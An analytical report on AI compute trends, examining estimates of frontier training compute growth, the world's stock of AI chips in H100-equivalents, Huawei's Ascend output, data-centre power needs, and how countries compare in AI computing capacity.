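Adding compute figures inferred from benchmark scores also made no noticeable difference in the one test Epoch AI reported. Epoch added 11 such figures, including those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to its comparison of Chinese and other models. But the final sample had 109 models, so at most about a tenth of them had inferred figures.

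### Chinese models

The same analysis found slower growth in China. Epoch identified the ten models with the most compute at each point in time, separately for China and for the rest of the world. It then kept only the language and multimodal models released since 2018, which left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. The best fit for the Chinese models bends in October 2021, while the best fit for the others is a single straight line.

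Epoch AI also reports results for other reasonable choices. The last column of the table shows how much the gap between the two groups would widen each year.

| Method | China since 2021 | Elsewhere | Gap widens each year by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's preferred fit | 2.9× (7.8 months) | 4.8× (5.3 months) | 66% |
| Only the largest model at each time | 3.1× (7.4 months) | 4.2× (5.8 months) | 35% |
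| Fit with the best score on one statistical test | 3.5× (6.6 months) | 4.3× (5.7 months) | 23% |

China's growth is slower in every row, but how much slower depends heavily on the method. Over three years, the gap would widen 4.5-fold with the preferred fit and less than twofold with the last one. The data stop in January 2025, so these rates don't cover the many Chinese models released since.

### Growth per model and growth of the chip stock

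In the overview of its 2026 research chapter, Stanford HAI reports that "the computing power behind these models" has grown roughly 3.3 times a year since 2022. Elsewhere in the chapter, 3.3 is the growth rate of the world's total stock of AI chips, which doubles every 7.0 months. That stock includes chips used to answer users' questions or run experiments, and chips owned by companies that train no large models. The figure therefore doesn't measure the growth of training compute, though a reader would naturally take it that way.

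For training compute itself, Epoch AI split the growth of frontier models since 2018 into three factors:

1.69 (number of chips) × 1.41 (speed of each chip) × 1.53 (training time) = 3.6 times a year

This is a little below the direct estimate of 4.2 because developers don't disclose all three numbers for every model. The first two multiply to 2.4, so the computing power used for a single run has grown more slowly than the world's stock of chips, although the two rates cover different periods. Training compute has grown faster than the stock because runs have also become longer.

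According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the length of training runs has been growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and frontier runs could last a full year by around 2029. Epoch considers runs longer than that unlikely under current conditions. Once runs stop getting longer, developers would need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

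Frontier labs have room to expand their compute faster than the world does. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the chip speed in the European Commission's H100 example, that would take about 32,000 H100s a full year, or 0.2 percent of what the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents could do in that time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole. If frontier labs come to hold a much larger share of the world's compute, their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the industry makes.

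Epoch AI has also published two doubling times for chips. In January 2026, its *Data Insights* reported that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. In October, Epoch reported that *new* capacity was doubling every nine months. The first figure covers all the chips in the world and the second covers the chips sold each quarter, so the difference doesn't show that growth slowed during 2026. Epoch reports that sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold (doubling every 4.6 months) in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth of the total stock will eventually slow to about the same rate, because recent chips will make up most of it.

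Growth in cost can also be confused with growth in compute. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) estimates from hardware purchases that "training requirements" have grown 2.4 to 3.0 times a year since 2016, doubling every eight to nine months. That range closely matches the growth in training costs that Cottier and colleagues found, so it probably describes dollars, not FLOP. Compute grows faster than cost because each dollar buys more computing power every year.

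### CSET's projection

In 2018, OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser (2022) extended this trend in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown's CSET, to work out when it could no longer continue.

They first estimated what the largest model on the trend line would cost at Google's cloud prices: over $450 million by the end of 2021, as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027.

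Lohn and Musser reached a similar conclusion from chip supply. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, though they thought this was probably too high. By December 2025, a model on the trend line would have needed all of those chips for three years. A tenfold error in the number of chips would move that date by only about 11 months, because the trend line rises tenfold in that time. They also expected communication between thousands of chips to become a bottleneck. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might have broken already.

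The table compares OpenAI's trend with the largest models Epoch had recorded at each date. The trend values for 2023 and 2025 are extrapolated from Lohn and Musser's figure of about one million petaFLOPS-days, or 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at the end of 2021.

| Date | Trend line | Largest known model | Trend line too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | GPT-3, 3 × 10²³ | 6 times |
| March 2023 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵ | 80 times |
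| December 2023 | 9.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10²⁵ | 200 times |
| July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 times |

Lohn and Musser were right that the trend couldn't last. It had probably ended before they wrote, since they noted that GPT-3 was already well below the trend line, and Epoch later dated the slowdown to around 2018. They also correctly expected growth to slow without stopping. But they advised governments to emphasize talent and better algorithms more, arguing that compute could no longer drive progress as it had. Training compute then kept growing four- to fivefold a year, and Grok 4 used well over a thousand times as much as GPT-3.

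Their estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released, was closer. They expected training to take at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice Epoch's later figure. They assumed the model would have 17.5 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as GPT-3 and ten times the leaked number.

*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) tested for a slowdown with Epoch's data, using only models trained with at least 10 percent of the previous record's compute. A line with a bend fitted the data far better than a straight one. Lohn took this as a sign that companies were becoming reluctant to spend more, and noted that the gaps between OpenAI's first four GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. The gaps then stopped growing, as GPT-5 followed GPT-4 in under 900 days.

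The cost argument still applies to today's slower trend, but it gives a later date. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year, doubling every 6.6 months. If GPT-4's $40 million training cost grew at that rate from 2023, the cost of the largest run would pass US GDP in about 2034. At the rate Cottier and colleagues found, 2.4 times a year (doubling every 9.5 months), it would pass US GDP around 2039.

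The trend will presumably slow well before then. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* bases its forecast on lead times instead of price. A company can rent $30 million of chips almost at once, but a data centre or power plant costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years. Each further increase in scale therefore takes longer to prepare.

### Missing figures since 2023

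Developers have disclosed much less since 2023, so the newest part of every growth curve depends on fewer and less reliable figures. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked 62 systems released up to August 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, whose files anyone can download, had a training compute figure. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had none, including every closed model from 2026. Costa chose these systems for an audit, so the exact shares don't apply to all models.

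The missing models probably include the largest, which makes growth look slower than it is. When the largest model has no figure, a smaller one takes its place in the top five. Suppose the frontier really grows 5 times a year, but the largest model with a known figure used only a third as much compute as the true largest. Over the last six years, growth would appear to be 4.2 times a year (doubling every 5.8 months), which is still within Epoch's interval. Over the last two years, it would appear to be only 2.9 times a year (doubling every 7.8 months). The long-run rate is therefore much more reliable than any claim about a recent slowdown.

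Figures inferred from benchmark scores can be too high, so filling the gaps with them can cause the opposite error. Epoch's test with 11 inferred figures does little to rule this out, because it was run before most of the closed models that Costa found without figures were released.

Missing figures could also distort the comparison between countries. Stanford HAI warns that the American lead in training compute can't be fully confirmed for recent years because US developers haven't reported how much compute they used. Many leading Chinese models are open, so outsiders can estimate their compute more easily. If the American figures stop while the Chinese ones continue, China will appear to catch up even if the real gap stays the same.

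Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing 4x a year at Anthropic (doubling every 6.0 months) and 3x a year at OpenAI (doubling every 7.6 months). This is some indirect evidence against a sharp slowdown in the growth of training compute, but the totals also cover serving customers, which may account for much of the increase.

Charts that show only the record-holder are the most sensitive to missing figures. The line stays flat when a larger model has no figure, and one overestimate can remain the record for years. Poleg draws such a chart from Epoch's data in *Frontier training compute* and warns that recent estimates may change. Epoch's page names Grok 4 as the largest known run and also lists a poll from July 2026, a year after Grok 4 came out. Unless the Grok 4 claim was out of date, the record had stood for a year in which the fivefold annual trend would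 have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A larger run probably did take place, but nobody could estimate its compute.

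## How many AI chips are there?

Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips, so every total is an estimate. The best-known estimate, from the 2026 AI Index, is 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It comes from Epoch AI's data on chip sales, and Nvidia chips make up over 60 percent of it. The data for the last months of the year were incomplete, so the true figure was probably closer to 20 million.

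### Three ways of counting

One way to estimate how many chips a company has sold is to divide its revenue from a chip by the chip's average price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, outside China for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. Chipmakers rarely disclose both numbers, so Epoch AI usually has to estimate the price and how the revenue divides between chip models. The method works badly for Amazon because it puts the chips it designs in its own data centres and rents out their computing power.

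Market research firms and bank analysts estimate shipments from what they learn about suppliers, factories and large buyers. Early in 2025, for example, Morgan Stanley forecast Amazon's chip supply from the packaging capacity that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had allotted to it. Packaging is one of the last steps before delivery, so such counts can exceed what customers have received. Analysts seldom publish their full workings. Epoch AI relies heavily on their public research, so its estimates and theirs aren't fully independent.

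The third way is to add up known sites, using satellite images, building permits and company statements. Epoch AI had found 5.2 million H100-equivalents in operation this way by March 31, 2026, about 26 percent of its estimate for the world. By September, coverage had reached 44 percent, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. *AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) put the coverage of an older dataset of computing clusters at 10 to 20 percent. A site count leaves out chips in small or unknown facilities and chips still waiting for installation, so it is better as a minimum than as a total. The coverage percentages depend on the sales estimates. If those are too low, Epoch's true coverage is lower than reported.

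### From revenue to chips

For Nvidia, Epoch starts with the "compute" revenue that the company reports every quarter, which came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2025. It subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using remarks from earnings calls, and divides each model's revenue by its price. For the H100 and its successor, the H200, Epoch assumes a 2024 price of $25,000 to $32,000. The lower price gives 28 percent more chips than the higher one for the same revenue.

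Epoch's model estimates that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by October 2025, compared with the 4 million Huang disclosed, and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell chips, compared with his 3 million. The two errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, but not in total computing power, because a Blackwell chip is much faster. Huang's slide gave 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so anyone who copied that number without reading the small print would have overstated Nvidia's Blackwell sales by a factor of two.

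Google's TPUs are harder to count because Google buys them from Broadcom, which reports revenue from AI chips but not the number sold. Epoch estimates that Google paid Broadcom $7 billion to $7.5 billion for TPUs in 2024. It estimates the price of each chip by adding Broadcom's profit margin to an estimate of the manufacturing cost. For example, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60 percent margin. Epoch's middle estimate for the price of the v7, the newest TPU in its data, is $12,000, while one research firm put it at $8,000. At the lower price, the same spending would buy 50 percent more chips.

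Epoch AI's largest known error was its estimate of how many Trainium2 chips Amazon had. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated that two data centres Amazon had built for Anthropic held 1.3 million of the chips, assumed that this was about half of all Trainium2s, and arrived at a total of 2.5 million. Epoch wrote in its data file that it was relatively confident more than 2 million had shipped. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had just over 1.4 million. Epoch adopted that number and later counted about 1 million chips at the two data centres.

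### What the 17.1 million leaves out

Stanford HAI's chart shows the world's capacity rising by 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025 and by only 0.5 million in the fourth. The chart's labels show why the fourth-quarter increase is so much smaller even though sales didn't collapse.

| Designer | End of September 2025 (millions) | End of December 2025 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
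| Nvidia | 10.66 | 11.38 |
| Google | 2.80 | 3.10 |
| Amazon | 1.49 | 1.88 |
| AMD | 1.02 | Missing |
| Huawei (the remainder) | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Total | 16.54 | 17.07 |

AMD's chips are apparently missing from the last total. The other four designers' chips add up to exactly 17.07 million if Huawei's count is 0.71 million, which is Epoch's estimate for Huawei over 2024 and 2025. A running total of chips sold can't fall, so AMD's 1.02 million should still be included.

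The Nvidia and Google figures stop early because Epoch had Nvidia's results only up to late October and Broadcom's only up to November 2. Epoch spreads each company's sales over calendar quarters, so the chart covers only about a month of the fourth quarter for Nvidia and Google. It shows them adding a combined 3.18 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter and 1.02 million in the fourth.

The Amazon figure is too high, because 1.88 million matches Epoch's old estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2s plus a million older chips. Using 1.4 million Trainium2s instead removes about 0.74 million. If Nvidia and Google kept selling at the third quarter's pace, the corrected total (in millions) is:

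17.07 + 1.02 (AMD) + 2.16 (Nvidia and Google) − 0.74 (Amazon) = 19.5

This calculation is rough, but the July 2026 version of Epoch's methodology also gives a total of about 20 million, of which over 10 million were sold in 2025.

Epoch has since published a figure of 20.2 million for March 31, 2026. That is hardly more than the corrected total for December, so it probably leaves out recent deliveries too. Sales have not slowed that much. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, and the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock in September 2025 grew at that rate, it would reach roughly 40 million H100-equivalents by the autumn of 2026.

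The late start of some of the data matters less. Epoch's figures for Nvidia and Google go back to 2022, but those for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin in 2024. The data up to the end of 2023 adds up to 1.57 million H100-equivalents, 9 percent of the AI Index's total, so even a large gap in those years would change the total by only a few percent. Growth rates are affected more, because Amazon, AMD and Huawei counted as zero until 2024 and then accounted for about a quarter of the 0.93 million H100-equivalents added in the first quarter of that year.

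Epoch doesn't subtract chips that have failed or been retired, which makes the total slightly too high. It also leaves out several designers, including Microsoft, Meta, Intel and startups such as Cerebras, which it believes together have less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates for individual chips a 90 percent interval of about 1.5 times in either direction. The second decimal in the table therefore helps in working out what the chart includes, but the estimates aren't accurate to that many digits.

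### Rival counts

Few other sources estimate the world total, so comparisons have to use one company and one year. For Nvidia in 2023, Epoch's quarterly figures add up to 1.10 million H100-equivalents. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, a LessWrong post by CharlesD, puts production that year at around 1 million. CharlesD started from Nvidia's data-centre revenue and estimates that Microsoft and Meta each received 150,000 H100s. Epoch also used Nvidia's revenue, so the agreement mainly shows that the two made similar assumptions about prices.

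The same caution applies to the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. Epoch estimates that Nvidia sold 963,000 of them in 2024. Reuters reported that analysts estimated sales of about 1 million, worth more than $12 billion. But Epoch used that report, among others, to choose the price in its calculation, so it was almost bound to get a similar number.

The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own chips in 2024. Epoch thinks about 300,000 of Amazon's chips that year were Trainium2s, which would leave 1 million older ones. A chart from SemiAnalysis implies only about 200,000 older ones, and Epoch uses the two figures as the ends of its range. Each older chip counts as about a fifth of an H100 in computing power, so the disputed 800,000 chips equal about 150,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1 percent of the world's stock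 at the end of 2025.

### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

Epoch compares chips with the H100 by peak speed with 8-bit numbers, because AI companies now use that format widely. For most chips, the choice of format doesn't affect the comparison, since halving the number of bits doubles the speed of both the chip and the H100.

The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit speeds matters for the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon. Its reported speed is 512 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 345 trillion with 16-bit ones, compared with about 1,979 trillion and 989 trillion for the H100. The Siyuan 590 therefore counts as about 0.26 of an H100 at 8-bit and 0.35 at 16-bit.

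8-bit: 512 ÷ 1,979 = 0.26 H100-equivalents

16-bit: 345 ÷ 989 = 0.35 H100-equivalents

Epoch estimates from Cambricon's annual report that the company sold about 110,000 of these chips in 2025. That is equivalent to 28,500 H100s when speeds are compared at 8 bits and 38,500 at 16 bits, which is 35 percent more. Some of the difference may come from poor information, since the 16-bit speed is taken from press reports and a photograph that supposedly shows a slide from a talk by Cambricon's co-founder. A third published measure, which multiplies speed by the number of bits, gives 0.28 H100-equivalents per chip, or about 31,000 in total.

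Older counts used the 16-bit format. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) used it to convert Nvidia's chips and Google's TPUs into H100 equivalents. Google's TPU v4 is equally fast in both formats, so it counts as 0.28 of an H100 in that system and 0.14 in Epoch's current one. Comparing Google's 2024 total with a newer one would therefore underestimate how much the company had added.

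Peak speed also leaves out memory, which often limits how fast a chip can answer users' questions. Epoch AI warns that its conversions are approximate and work best for training. The H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, so the 963,000 sold in 2024 amount to 144,000 H100-equivalents. In November 2026 Epoch introduced a separate index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power.

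### Huawei's output in 2025

The widest disagreement is over Huawei, which makes China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascends that year (Investing.com, *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025*, 2025). Industry analysts expected about four times as many. SemiAnalysis forecast 805,000 (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, 2025). The bank Mizuho expected more than 700,000, according to Wccftech (*Huawei will likely sell over 700000 units of its Ascend 910 series*). TrendForce cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei would deliver over 800,000.

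The table converts these estimates to H100-equivalents at Epoch's rates, about 0.35 for each older Ascend 910B and 0.77 for each 910C. The Commerce Department gave no split between models, so the table's last figure is calculated as if every chip were a 910C.

| Source | 910B | 910C | All Ascends | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | – | – | At most 200,000 | At most 154,000 |
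| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 394,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 558,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

Part of the gap probably comes from what Kessler was counting. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him on "production capacity", while the analysts estimated finished or delivered chips. Some of the silicon in those chips could have been made before 2025 or outside China. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, the main pieces of silicon in the chips, from TSMC in violation of US export controls. A 910B needs one die and a 910C needs two. By their count, Huawei's shipments in 2024 and 2025 needed about 2 million dies, not counting losses in assembly. Huawei could therefore have shipped 800,000 chips in 2025 even if Chinese factories had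 made none of the dies.

Epoch also suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. That would explain the gap only if Chinese production was small, and Patel and colleagues think it wasn't. They expected Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though Huawei lacked the memory chips to finish them all. They call the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". So different definitions can explain some of the dispute, but the two sides probably also disagree about how well SMIC's factories were working. Mizuho estimated that only about 30 percent of SMIC's chips were usable.

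The more believable range for chips delivered is 700,000 to 800,000. But the estimates in the table that support it are not all independent, because Epoch took its number of 910Cs from SemiAnalysis. The table's estimates are also forecasts or syntheses of forecasts, not counts that Huawei has confirmed. SemiAnalysis estimates 15 percent more chips than Bernstein but about 40 percent more computing power, because it expects far more of the chips to be 910Cs.

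The dispute hardly affects the world total, because Epoch's 530,000 H100-equivalents are about 5 percent of what chip designers sold worldwide in 2025. But a fourfold difference in output could change a judgment about whether export controls have held back China's own chip industry.

### From chips to gigawatts

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice the average consumption of New York City. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) repeated the comparison. A few months later, the AI Index gave 29.6 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State. Both numbers come from Epoch's sales data, but the January figure covers only the chips. The AI Index multiplied its own figure for the chips, 11.8 gigawatts, by about 2.5 to include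 cooling, networking and other equipment.

Epoch uses a lower multiplier elsewhere. *AI Chip Sales* describes a data centre's power draw as roughly twice that of its chips, and Epoch's formula for the power used in a training run also implies a multiplier of about 2. With that multiplier, the world total would be 23.6 gigawatts, 6 gigawatts less than the AI Index reports.

Whether the power figure covers the chip, the server or the whole building may explain the difference. In one example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses 1,500 watts of computing equipment per H100. The chip itself is rated at 700 watts, so servers and networking bring the total to 2.1 times the chip's rating. If cooling and other building systems add another 17 percent, the total reaches 2.5 times the rating.

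The multiplier matters just as much when trackers estimate chip counts from power capacity. Epoch AI converted the total power capacity that OpenAI disclosed for its data centres into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. For a given amount of power, a multiplier of 2.5 gives 20 percent fewer chips than a multiplier of 2.

The 29.6 gigawatts is the capacity needed to run every chip at full power at once. Epoch starts from each chip's thermal design power, roughly the most it can draw continuously, and includes chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on, so neither factor gives the electricity AI actually uses.

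## Which countries hold the computing power?

In every source that measures AI computing capacity, the United States is far ahead of China, but its lead ranges from about fivefold to fourteenfold. Among sources that instead count data centres or cloud locations, one ranks China fourth, behind Germany, and another ranks it ahead of the United States.

### Counting data centres

Cloudscene counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China, and the AI Index uses these figures. A data centre may hold websites or company records and no AI chips, and those with AI chips vary widely in size. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Stanford HAI warns that the count does not reflect such differences or how much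 of each data centre is in use.

Germany's lead over China disappears when countries are compared by computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the whole European Union, including Germany, had about 50,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025, less than half of China's 110,000.

Cloudscene's figure for China also looks low. Jiangsu province alone had 284 data centres in operation at the end of 2025, according to the Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). That is nearly two-thirds of Cloudscene's national total, so the province probably counts many facilities that Cloudscene leaves out.

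The World Bank's *Compute* shows a much smaller American lead in the number of data centres. It uses data from the research firm TeleGeography on co-location centres, whose owners rent out space to other companies. The United States has 26 percent of these centres and China about 11 percent, a ratio of 2.4 to 1, compared with 12 to 1 in Cloudscene's data. Measured by electrical capacity, the shares are 39 and 7 percent, so the average American centre has more than twice the capacity of the average Chinese one.

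### Counting cloud regions

The OECD's method is to look for AI chips instead of buildings. It comes from a working paper by OECD and Oxford researchers, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta and colleagues, 2025).

*The geography of AI compute*, an OECD paper, covers nine of the largest cloud providers and puts their share of the world's spending on public cloud services at over 70 percent. It lists each provider's cloud regions, using the provider's website and the pages where customers order computing time, and records which AI chips each region offers. It then adds up the results by country and separates countries whose clouds can train advanced models from those whose clouds can only run them. In the remaining countries, these providers have no AI chips for rent.

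A 2023 pilot study of six providers found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, including 101 regions in OECD countries. Of the OECD's 38 members, 13 had public clouds that could train advanced models, four had clouds that could only run them, and 21 had neither.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), by three of the same researchers, later applied the method to all nine providers. It found AI chips for rent in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*. The later figure covers more providers and includes countries outside the OECD, so the rise from 13 to 24 doesn't measure growth.

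The ranking that puts China ahead of the United States comes from an earlier version of the Oxford research. In 2024 TIME reported that China had more cloud regions with AI chips of any kind than the United States, but that the United States had eight regions where customers could rent H100s and China had none. TIME pointed out that these counts cover only what cloud companies advertise, and that smugglers had brought restricted chips into China.

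OECD.AI now uses a finer unit, the availability zone. A cloud region contains one or more zones, and each zone may contain several data centres. OECD software queries seven providers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba) and retrieves the chips on offer in each zone. The OECD plans to add others, including Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave. It sorts the chips into four tiers:

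| Tier | Can train | Can fine-tune | Can run models | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nvidia H100, B300 and A40 |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Nvidia V100 and L4 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | Nvidia T4, Amazon Inferentia |
| 4 | No | No | No | Nvidia P100 |

Each zone gets the tier of its best chip. The main indicator is the share of a country's own zones in each tier, which is easy to misread. A country with two zones, both offering H100s, would have 100 percent of its zones in the top tier. A country with 50 zones, 20 of them offering H100s, would have 40 percent, despite having ten times as many zones with H100s.

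The tiers also group very different chips together. A zone that offers a few A40s, an older and much slower chip, counts the same as one with thousands of B300s. Google's TPU v3 appears in both the top tier and a lower one, so at least one of those entries is a mistake. The OECD's list has no Huawei Ascend chips or Nvidia H20s, so its data miss some of the most common AI chips in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts Chinese purchases of H20s at about 1.5 million.

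The OECD can't tell how many chips a zone contains because cloud providers don't disclose the number. Its data also leave out private clusters and government machines. The method is useful for finding out whether a university or small company can rent suitable chips inside its own country.

### Adding up known clusters

Pilz and colleagues added up computing power directly. They define an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on one campus with at least 1 percent of the performance of the largest system at the time. By March 2025 the threshold was about 2,000 H100-equivalents. They searched the web for announcements one 12-day period at a time, used GPT-4o to extract the names of possible systems from more than 20,000 websites, and checked them by hand. Two analysts also searched in Chinese. Pilz and colleagues keep the details of the Chinese search private because websites cited in earlier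 public reports had disappeared or started serving malware.

The collection is now Epoch AI's GPU clusters dataset. According to Epoch AI's *Data on GPU clusters* (2025), the file refreshes daily.

In March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the dataset and China 15 percent, measured at 16-bit speeds. That is a ratio of 5 to 1. In H100-equivalents, the American total was 850,000 and the Chinese one 110,000, or nearly 8 to 1. The conversion to H100-equivalents uses each chip's speed in the lowest-precision format it supports and compares it with the H100's 8-bit speed. Known Chinese clusters probably have more chips without a fast 8-bit mode, so they do worse in this comparison. (The text of the paper gives the ratio as almost 9 to 1, which doesn't match its own totals.)

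The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, so its country shares are accurate only if coverage is similar in every country. But coverage varies widely by company. Pilz and colleagues found that the dataset includes about 43 percent of Meta's reported chips, 5 percent of Google's, 3 percent of ByteDance's and none of Tencent's. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch's data as lower bounds.

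Pilz and colleagues checked their Chinese total against an estimate of the country's whole capacity from the research firm IDC. Their data covered 10 to 20 percent of that capacity, about the same as their coverage of the world, so they concluded that the country shares are roughly right. But if IDC missed half of China's capacity, China's true share would be much higher than 15 percent.

The shares also change a lot over time. China had about 20 percent at the start of 2019, 40 percent at the start of 2022 and 15 percent in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues don't know whether the 2022 peak was real, because adding one large system can shift the result significantly. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* analysed 482 existing clusters from Epoch's file and got 77.6 percent for the United States and 10.8 percent for China.

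### Why the Top500 list gives a different answer

The Top500 list has ranked the world's supercomputers since 1993. As of June 2025, the United States had 35 percent of the 500 systems and about half of their total computing capacity, according to the World Bank. China had about 9 percent of the systems and at most 2 percent of the capacity.

China's share is so small partly because its supercomputer owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, probably to avoid American sanctions. Participation is voluntary, and cloud companies also have little reason to interrupt profitable work to run the test.

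The LINPACK test measures how fast a machine solves equations with 64-bit numbers, while AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku get similar scores on LINPACK, 5.6 × 10¹⁷ and 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. With 8-bit numbers, Eagle is nearly seven times as fast as Fugaku, because only Eagle has AI chips.

China still builds machines that, like Fugaku, have only general-purpose processors. Dongarra (2026) describes a new one in Shenzhen called LineShine. Such a machine can score well on LINPACK but would probably not count as an AI supercomputer in Epoch's data.

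### Counting planned sites as if they existed

Epoch's dataset includes both existing and planned clusters, with a column that distinguishes them. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* used the data to rank countries and gave the United States 39.7 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the AI Index's total for the whole world at the end of 2025. A chart from Voronoi (2025) gives almost the same figure for the United States and puts the United Arab Emirates second, with more than 23 million, and Saudi Arabia third, with over 7 million.

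Epoch AI lists the sites behind these totals. One campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030, accounts for 20 million H100-equivalents, and a related project accounts for another 2.5 million. Three planned Saudi entries add up to 7.1 million. The American total apparently includes 20 million for a rumoured Meta campus that Epoch marks as "Unlikely".

Some of this capacity is also counted twice. The 2.5-million project in Abu Dhabi is part of the larger campus, and a column in the dataset shows which entries build on earlier ones. For sites with no known chips, Epoch AI estimates computing power from the planned electricity supply and assumes that chips will become 1.26 times as efficient each year. These estimates are reasonable for a list of plans, but not for ranking countries by the computing power they have now.

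Voronoi's chart gives the United Arab Emirates about 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to match more than 120 H100s, which suggests that something is wrong.

### China's official figures

The Chinese government publishes a national total for "intelligent computing power" (智能算力), meaning capacity for AI. The unit is the EFLOPS, or 10¹⁸ operations per second. Some reports use the PFLOPS, which is a thousand times smaller, so 1.88 million PFLOPS and 1,880 EFLOPS are the same amount. CGTN (2026) specifies that the speeds are for 16-bit numbers. One EFLOPS is roughly the combined peak speed of 1,011 H100s in that format.

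| Date | Official figure (EFLOPS) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | 9.9 million |

The first figure comes from a government-backed conference and appears in Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025). The second is from the National Data Administration, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supplied the rest, as reported in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) and *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI*.

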